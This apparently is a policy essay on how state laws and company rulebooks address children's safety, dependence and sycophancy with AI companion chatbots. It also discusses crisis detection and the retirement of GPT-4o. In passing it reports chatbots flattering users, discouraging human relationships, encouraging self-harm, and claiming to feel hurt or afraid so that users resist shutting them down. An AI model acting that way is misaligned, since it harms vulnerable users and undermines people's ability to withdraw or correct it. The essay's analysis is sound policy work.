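Independent auditors will examine whether operators follow their own policies and the law. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's release if that is later, and audits must be repeated every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment shows that the change would increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, since a small companion app may be riskier than a large general assistant.

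Auditors must describe how the operator tested its safeguards, but the law does not require them to study children who use the product. A company could therefore pass an audit without learning whether its users had become lonelier. The full reports are confidential, but operators must publish a high-level summary and the attorney general can obtain a report for cause.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Children can sue over some violations if they suffered actual harm, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. A girl who replaced her friends with a chatbot and felt no distress would probably not qualify.

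SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including the three-hour reminder. California laws usually take effect on January 1, but the new safeguards do not start until July 1, 2027. For six months, the state may therefore require less protection for children than it does now.

### Connecticut and the "foreseeably capable" test

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires operators of AI companions to have measures "that meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent specified harmful interactions with users they know or have reason to believe are under 18. Tech Policy Press describes the law differently, as prohibiting companions for minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companions are capable of such interactions. That test resembles the one in California's vetoed bill.

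Almost any language model can give a harmful reply if enough people talk to it. If a chatbot encouraged self-harm in one conversation out of a million, and children had a million conversations with it every day, it would do so about once a day. A strict test of capability could therefore bar minors from general assistants altogether. Connecticut instead judges operators by the precautions they take.

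The weakness of Connecticut's approach is that companies largely set industry standards themselves. Failure rates on Huang and colleagues' test of social behavior varied widely between companies, so Connecticut's courts would have to decide which company's performance counts as the standard, or whether the industry has a standard yet.

Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains that the law prohibits fostering "inappropriate emotional dependence" in minors without defining it. It also prohibits optimizing engagement in ways that disregard the safeguards for minors. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, which take effect on January 1, 2027.

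Connecticut's crisis protocol, which covers users of any age, takes some account of what a user has said before. If someone expresses a risk of suicide or self-harm again after a first referral, the chatbot must refer them to mental health services in a way consistent with clinical best practices. This is a sensible response to cases like Adam's.

### The common pattern

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 1, 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. The table shows what those laws had in common before New York and California added their newest ones.

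| Provision | States | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | All 12 | One notice, repeated notices or a permanent label |
| Crisis protocol | All 12 | Several also cover violence, eating disorders or severe emotional crises |
| Extra protection for minors | All but New York and Rhode Island | Usually "reasonable measures" against sexual content, manipulation and dependence |
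| Duty to estimate users' ages | Colorado and Georgia | Georgia's depends on the risk of access to sexual content |
| Exceptions for business or narrow tools | All but Hawaii | Some exclude chatbots confined to a video game |

New York's new law adds protections for minors that the state had lacked. Disclosure and crisis referral remain the only protections that all twelve states require, and they are among the simplest to add to an existing product.

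### Which laws cover a general assistant

A definition based on design gives the maker of a general assistant the most room to argue that the law doesn't cover it. New York's earlier companion law, from 2025, covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, according to the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. A company could say it designed its assistant to answer questions, even if many users confide in it.

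California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. The chatbot must give adaptive, humanlike responses and be capable of meeting a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. ChatGPT can do this even if most people use it for work. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims likewise concludes that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law covers it, unless an exemption applies. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and few general assistants could meet that condition.

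New York's new definition does not mention relationships. The Business Council objected that it would cover every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. An earlier version of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), called these systems "advanced chatbots". Legislators changed the name to "covered AI companion" but kept the definition. They also added an exemption for research, efficiency and technical tools that cannot respond on other topics.

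In New York, a coding assistant that answers only questions about code would be exempt, while a math tutor that also chats about a student's bad day would not. This is a good distinction because it depends on what users can talk about, not on what the company calls its product. It may also lead companies to make educational tools less conversational. Some students would lose a little encouragement, but they would be much less likely to confide in the tools.

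New York's new law restricts what a chatbot does with children and with people whose age the operator has not checked. California's new law lets operators either determine users' ages or apply most of the child protections to everyone. If a company chose the second option, its chatbot could not encourage the man in the earlier examples who no longer phones his brother to rely on it. Otherwise, neither law would do much for him. The woman whose chatbot agrees that her coworkers are plotting against her would lose the protection of New York's ban on sycophancy once she proved that she was an adult.

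### Whether reminders and referrals work

The evidence for the most common requirements is weak. Labeling a reply as AI made no significant difference in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, but the experiment tested only one label on one reply, so repeated reminders could still help.

Reminders to take a break every three hours could help someone who has lost track of time, but not anyone whose sessions are shorter. A girl who talked to a chatbot for two hours every night for three months would spend 180 hours with it and never see a reminder. Connecticut requires hourly notices for minors when a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, but these notices only disclose that it is AI. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that companies may use the shorter interval for everyone because it is simpler.

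Crisis referrals are easier to defend, since they have little downside and may reach people who would not otherwise have looked for help. Adam's case shows that referrals are not enough for everyone, but it does not show how often they succeed. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many referrals they issued, but not how many people contacted a crisis line, which would be much more informative. The direct connection in SB 1119 could make those contacts easier to count.

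### Vagueness, lost benefits and free speech

Critics of New York's law object most often to its wording. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can clarify some of this by issuing rules with examples, as Colorado's attorney general has started to do. The rule on unprompted questions about feelings needs a clear exception for safety, preferably one that legislators write into the law.

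In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, Sepe (2026) argued on behalf of the technology industry that vague definitions would discourage companies from offering helpful AI to young people. He proposed protecting only children under 13, so that teenagers' access to information would not be restricted. The concern about lost benefits has some basis, since experiments by De Freitas and colleagues found that companions can relieve loneliness, at least briefly. But Sepe's age limit would have left Adam Raine, Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta unprotected, as they were 16, 14 and 13. Most of New York's rules also do not restrict factual information, and a chatbot can explain photosynthesis or depression without claiming to be a friend.

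Supporters see the focus on behavior as the law's main strength. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) argues that the law makes AI safer by removing features that simulate companionship. The group's chief executive, Jim Steyer, called it the strongest law of its kind in the country. It is the most detailed of these laws about relationships, but nobody has yet shown that children who use a chatbot without these features are better off.

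Age checks also affect adults, who may not want to identify themselves before asking about an illness or an abusive partner. New York's requirements to delete data and offer alternatives reduce this problem, but users still have to trust whoever performs the check.

The free-speech objection is strongest against the bans on opinions and flattery, because they regulate what a chatbot says. Limits on memory or time would be easier to defend under Judge Anne Conway's approach in the Garcia case, which separated an app's design from the ideas its characters expressed. But courts could still block these limits. Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court recently blocked a Virginia requirement comparable to a one-hour daily default for minors on social media. If a court struck down one provision of New York's or California's new law, the rest of that law would stand.

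### A general duty of care

A list of prohibited behaviors covers only the behaviors legislators anticipated. It also applies mostly to individual replies, so it can miss harm that builds up over many permitted replies. Legislators could instead impose a duty of care, which would require operators to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users, however it arose. An operator that learned from its own data that some users were becoming isolated would have to respond, even if no reply had broken a rule.

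California has adopted a limited version of this for children in SB 1119, which requires operators to reduce the risks they identify. *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), which addressed an April draft, called defining harm one of the most important and difficult tasks. A general duty would face the same difficulty. Under a broad definition, companies cannot tell in advance what they must prevent, and courts may judge them with hindsight, but a definition as narrow as California's excludes most cases of dependence.

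Specific rules and general duties work better together. A rule against chatbots pleading with a child to stay is easy to follow and enforce, while a general duty can cover harms that nobody has listed. For adults, a duty to investigate and respond to signs of serious harm would be easier to justify than a ban on warmth or opinions, because it would leave them free to choose the chatbot they like.

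### Federal preemption

Congress could override these state laws with a national one. Levy reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI, and that President Donald Trump has warned states against regulating it. Trump's executive order challenging state AI laws adds to the uncertainty, though such an order cannot ordinarily repeal a state statute. Unless Congress acts or a court intervenes, companies will have to comply with each state's rules or apply the strictest ones everywhere.

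A federal minimum that states were free to exceed could help by protecting children in states without chatbot laws of their own. But a federal law that barred stricter state rules could replace New York's twelve rules with little more than a disclosure notice and a hotline number.

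## Company rules for how models should behave

State laws give adults little more than notices and crisis referrals, but AI companies also write rules, which apply to users of every age. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic has Claude's constitution, and Microsoft has a draft code of conduct. These model-behavior standards set out how a model should act toward users, whatever they are using it for. OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models not to flatter people or encourage unhealthy reliance. However, evaluators can check most of these rules only one reply at a time, and neither company publishes much evidence about what happens to users over months. A standard could cover whole relationships, but it would have real drawbacks for users.

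### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) gives the Spec's core values as faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The table lists the rules most relevant to dependence, belief change and self-harm. Its sources are OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the earlier versions, and Constantin (2026) and *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) for the latest.

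| Rule | Version | What an evaluator would have to read |
|---|---|---|
| Respond safely to signs of self-harm, delusions or mania | October 27, 2025 | One reply |
| Do not contribute to isolation or emotional reliance | October 27, 2025 | One reply for an obvious violation, months of chats for a gradual one |
| Do not help teenagers conceal harm, and encourage them to involve trusted adults | December 18, 2025 | One conversation |
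| Keep relational interactions with teenagers appropriate | August 18, 2026 | Many conversations |
| Handle false or unsupported premises properly | August 18, 2026 | One reply |
| Do not tell people what they want to hear | October 29, 2026 | Replies to opposite versions of the same story |
| Use memories and past chats to understand what people want | October 29, 2026 | Several conversations |

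The rule on isolation in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) comes from a section called "Respect real-world ties", which has examples about emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. The rule has "root" authority, the highest level, so neither users nor developers can override it. A company that builds a companion app on an OpenAI model should therefore not be able to instruct the model to keep users away from their friends.

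Rules with less authority could weaken over time. In the 2025 version, users could implicitly override the lowest level, called guidelines, and OpenAI listed a user's history among the cues a model could rely on. If a man has thanked a chatbot for its praise every night for three months, the model could reasonably infer that he wants more. A rule against flattery would need a higher level of authority to protect him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

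Under the 2025 version, a model also should not let its own earlier messages influence how it interprets higher-level rules. In a long conversation, forty sympathetic replies should not make the next one less careful. But OpenAI explains that some ChatGPT conversations grow too long for the model to process. The system then keeps the newest and most relevant parts, so a remark about suicide from the first week could be missing by the twelfth, and the user may not know what the system has dropped.

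The newer guidance on memory treats a user's history mainly as evidence of what the user wants. That history can also show that the user is getting worse, and a rule about how users change over time would have to use that evidence.

OpenAI addresses the risk of paternalism in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people when they most need its abilities, while one that privately decides what they "really" want undermines their agency. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In the case of the man who no longer phones his brother, a model could mention that he used to talk about his brother and could ask whether he misses him, but it should not refuse to chat until he calls.

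Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for rules on dependence, where most cases are difficult. If a user writes that nobody else understands him, a kind reply on the first night might be a poor one on the hundredth, so a useful example would show both situations.

### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft

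Anthropic released its constitution for Claude on January 21, 2026, replacing a simpler list of principles (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). *Claude's constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, calls for Claude to consider people's long-term well-being as well as their immediate wishes. Claude should not flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that does not serve their real interests. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while also caring that the person has support elsewhere.

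One of the constitution's tests is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude. The test concerns a relationship over time, and it sensibly separates a programmer who is glad to have help with code from someone who wishes he could stop using Claude. It is harder to apply to the dependent man, who may say he is perfectly happy, because Claude cannot easily tell whether he would still say so after a month of having dinner with his brother.

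Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. A model with good judgment may do better in situations that nobody listed, including slow changes in a user's life. But rules are easier to audit, because a regulator can check whether a chatbot told a user to avoid his family but would struggle to check whether it had been a good influence.

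Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks, and that it requires models to accept shutdown. Those priorities protect people's power to stop a system, but they do little for a user who does not want to stop using it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so no model's behavior could show whether it works, but it plans to use a revised version from 2027.

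### What the companies publish about compliance

OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the document describes intended behavior, and that only actual use can show how well the models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on testing models against such documents, notes that the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 violated OpenAI's specification.

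OpenAI has since described tests of how well its models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026) and tests for emotional reliance and mental health (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October 2025 update, but it reported the drop in unsatisfactory replies as a percentage, from which readers can't work out how many remain. If 10 percent of replies had been unsatisfactory, a 65 percent cut would leave 3.5 percent, or nearly two a night on average for someone who sends fifty messages a night.

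OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for some users on the day it published the latest Spec. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the change applied to Free and Go users and to people using ChatGPT without signing in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limits. The announcement includes no measurements of flattery before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped or whether the main paid model needed it too.

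Anthropic reports how Claude performs in tests on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. In the constitution, it also promises to be open about where Claude's behavior departs from what Anthropic intended, for example in system cards. Anthropic's disempowerment study is more informative about ordinary use than tests are, and it included unflattering results. But none of this evidence comes from following the same users for months.

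Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, compared OpenAI's rules with Australia's online safety code and the 2025 companion laws in New York and California. They considered OpenAI a world leader in addressing unhealthy relationships with chatbots but "light on accountability and transparency". Australia's code had strong access controls and accountability but did less to address relationships. Companies have had little independent help improving their rules. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance on writing them and lists eight open problems.

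### Five rules for a whole relationship

The evidence on dependence and belief change supports at least five rules that apply to more than a single reply. Regulators or standards bodies would have to choose the thresholds, because no study yet supports particular numbers.

| Rule | Test | Threshold to be set |
|---|---|---|
| No training toward time spent | Auditors inspect the reward signals and the measures a company uses to approve updates | How far time per user may rise after an update before the company must investigate |
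| Steady assessments | A simulated user repeats a claim in ten sessions without new evidence and asks each time how likely it is | Largest change allowed between the first answer and the last |
| No discouraging of other relationships | A simulated user mentions relatives, quarrels and invitations over several sessions | Highest share of conversations in which the chatbot may discourage contact |
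| Crisis responses that use earlier signals | Evaluators send the same ambiguous message with and without an earlier warning sign | How much more often the chatbot must check on the user who gave the warning |
| Care when a model changes or disappears | The company makes the change for a random group of consenting users first and surveys everyone | Minimum notice, and the rise in distress that would pause the change |

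In March 2026, OpenAI committed to optimizing for users' benefit rather than revenue or time on its site that does not benefit them. This commitment requires someone to decide which time is beneficial. A flat ban on using time as a training target avoids that decision, but training on user ratings could still increase time spent, because users may give high ratings to whatever keeps them talking. Auditors should therefore look at outcomes as well. If time per user rose by a fifth after an update, the company should find out whether people were learning more or finding it harder to leave.

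Small habits of speech can matter, such as teasers like "You'll never believe…", which invite the user to send another message. An update to GPT-5.3 in March 2026 reduced them. If companies were banned from training models to increase the time users spend with them, they would lose a useful signal, since people also spend longer with a tutor that explains things well. But companies have other ways to measure learning, so they would probably lose less by following this rule than any of the other four.

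The rule on steady assessments would help the woman who suspects her coworkers. The chatbot breaks the rule if it puts the chance of a plot at 10 percent in the first session and 40 percent in the tenth when she has told it nothing new. A test of this rule also needs a control, because a model that never changes its estimate would pass. In the control, she shows the chatbot an email in which her manager discusses replacing her, and its estimate should rise.

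Sometimes repetition is evidence. A man who mentions chest pain on Monday and again on Thursday has shown that the pain has lasted, and the chatbot should treat it as more serious. Evaluators would therefore have to choose claims that repetition doesn't make more likely to be true. Even then, a user who hears the same doubts ten times may feel dismissed and switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

A rule against discouraging other relationships could be very strict, since a chatbot has hardly any good reason to tell a lonely person that he needs nobody else, as Replika told a simulated user. But a rule that always favored contact would be dangerous for a woman whose husband hits her. The chatbot must be free to help her leave, even though it hears only her side and will sometimes misjudge a relationship. It would be enough to prohibit a chatbot from presenting itself as a substitute for people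 or inventing reasons to avoid them, without requiring it to promote any particular relationship.

The rule that models should use earlier warning signs is the most valuable in a crisis, but it also intrudes the most on privacy. Only a system with some memory could have detected how steeply the number of flagged messages in Adam Raine's account was rising. A company could store a dated note that a warning occurred, but not the conversation, and delete it after a fixed period. Even a short note is sensitive, because an abusive partner or a court might obtain it. New York's ban on using minors' older disclosures has no safety exception, so legislators might have to amend it before companies could apply this rule to children there.

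### One correct alarm in eight

Suppose a company builds a detector for the 0.15 percent of weekly users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. It has 95 percent sensitivity, which means it catches 95 of every 100 such users. It also has 99 percent specificity, so it correctly ignores 99 of every 100 other users. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

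| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Other users | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alarms are correct, or about one in eight. With 900 million weekly users, there would be more than 10 million alarms a week. If a trained reviewer spent five minutes on each, the company would need over 21,000 full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people who were not in danger.

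Looking at a user's history can help. The detector could raise an alarm only after flagging someone in two separate weeks. If the signs persist and the detector's errors are independent from week to week, it would catch 1,354 of the 1,500 and wrongly flag about 100 others, so 93 percent of alarms would be correct. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a novelist writing about suicide could set off the detector every week. Requiring two flags would also miss about twice as many people at risk as requiring one, and a week is too long to wait in an emergency.

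The better solution is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. After one uncertain signal, a chatbot can ask a user directly whether he is thinking about suicide, because a mistaken question does little harm. Notifying a parent requires more evidence, and sending the police requires much more. Using the same threshold for all three would either bother a great many people or help too few.

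### Warmth and adults' choices

A company worried about lawsuits could train its chatbot to answer any sadness with a hotline number and a change of subject, which would protect the company better than the user. Empathy was part of what relieved loneliness in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, so a colder model may relieve it less. A person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may also hear a standard referral as a rejection. Evaluators should therefore have clinicians and people who have been through a crisis rate replies for warmth as well as safety, and a model should have to pass on both.

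Adults may also have good reasons for wanting an artificial friend. Fraser and colleagues argue that emotional relationships with chatbots are not inherently unhealthy and often complement human ones. People value these systems for being reliable and free of social risk. A standard that treated affection for a chatbot as a symptom would interfere with many users who are doing well. Four of the five rules limit what companies do and leave adults free to talk for as long as they like. The other rule, on using earlier crisis signals, can lead a company to intervene in someone's life.

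Adults could also set rules for themselves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person's immediate desires from their desires about those desires. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who wants to quit satisfies only the immediate desire. A man who notices that he is talking to a chatbot too much could ask it to stop at eleven each night and remind him on Sundays to phone his brother. If he later wanted to cancel these rules, the chatbot could make him wait a day. This would be far less paternalistic than a limit the company chose, but it would help only people who notice the problem.

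### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days, the company restored the model for paying customers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on February 13. It later gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before retiring o3, although far fewer people were probably attached to o3, a model built for reasoning.

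OpenAI had good safety reasons to retire GPT-4o, including its sycophancy and its weak results in multi-turn self-harm tests. But its most dependent users were likely to suffer most from losing it, as the growing sadness at the end of the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests. The protests do not show how many people were seriously harmed, because users who did not mind the change had no reason to post about it.

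Knox and colleagues list "vulnerability to product sunsetting" among the potentially harmful traits of AI companions. They define harm by asking whether a person is worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A man who grieves for GPT-4o might have been better off if he had never used it, or if OpenAI had designed it to be less absorbing or withdrawn it more gradually. The company can therefore be responsible for harm both when it creates an attachment and when it withdraws the product.

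They also introduce the term "empathic shutdown problem", which fits the difficulty OpenAI faced. People who feel for a system may resist switching it off even when there are good reasons to do so. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who had come to care about his chatbot and worried about what would happen to it if he could no longer talk to it. Other users felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion, and some companions have made this worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid.

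A company should not keep a dangerous model running because its users would miss it. If it did, the models that were best at creating attachment would be the hardest to remove. Users' distress is a reason to withdraw a model carefully, with longer notice, a way to save old conversations, and human support for people who ask for it. The notice period needs an exception for emergencies, because 90 days' notice would leave people in danger when a model is encouraging self-harm. OpenAI was right to withdraw the April 2025 update within days.

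Companies also change models without retiring them. Between late January and mid-March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 would be more conversational and then more measured, and that GPT-5.3 would use fewer caveats and then fewer teasers. When it retired GPT-5.1 that March, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. This spares users an abrupt ending, but those attached to a chatbot may find that it suddenly answers differently. With a notice in the conversation, they would at least know that the company had changed the model and that they had done nothing wrong.

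Knox and colleagues discuss Tamagotchis, small digital pets from the 1990s. Children were upset when their pets died of neglect, but some pets had a gentler ending in which they grew up, found a partner and left. The researchers suggest that a happy story like this could make it easier to part with an AI companion. Such a story might suit a toy, but a plain explanation would better serve an adult who already half believes that a chatbot has feelings.

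### What therapists owe their clients

Therapists also have long, intimate and unequal relationships with people who may come to depend on them, and their profession has rules for this. The American Psychological Association's ethics code bars psychologists from exploiting their clients. They must end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit from it, or is being harmed by it. Before ending it, they should normally discuss the decision with the client and suggest other help. They may also break confidentiality to protect someone from harm.

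These duties correspond closely to the five rules. A company that trains a model to maximize the time users spend with it is acting like a therapist who keeps a client in treatment for the fees. A good therapist remembers what a client said last month, wants the client to have other relationships, and prepares the client before moving away. The duty to end therapy is especially relevant because relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint, as Knox and colleagues observe.

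The analogy with therapists fails in several ways, however. A client and a therapist agree on what they are trying to achieve, so they can tell whether therapy is working. Most chatbot users have made no such agreement, and many want help with homework. A company that applied a therapist's duties to all of them would have to assess the mental health of people who never asked for treatment. A chatbot that behaved too much like a therapist might also lead users to think it was one, which Colorado's chatbot law tries to prevent.

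A therapist sees a few dozen clients at set times and can lose a license for misconduct, whereas a chatbot talks to millions of people at any hour and has no license. Any duty therefore has to fall on the company. Partly for this reason, Fraser and colleagues argue for a general duty of care. They want providers to respond to users' needs and take responsibility for the power they gain by selling intimacy, in addition to managing a fixed list of risks.

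Some good practices would become harmful if a chatbot company copied them. When a client stops coming, a therapist may phone to ask how he is. If a company sent a caring message to everyone who stopped logging in, the message would be hard to distinguish from an advertisement, and it would reach the dependent man just as he was managing to stay away.
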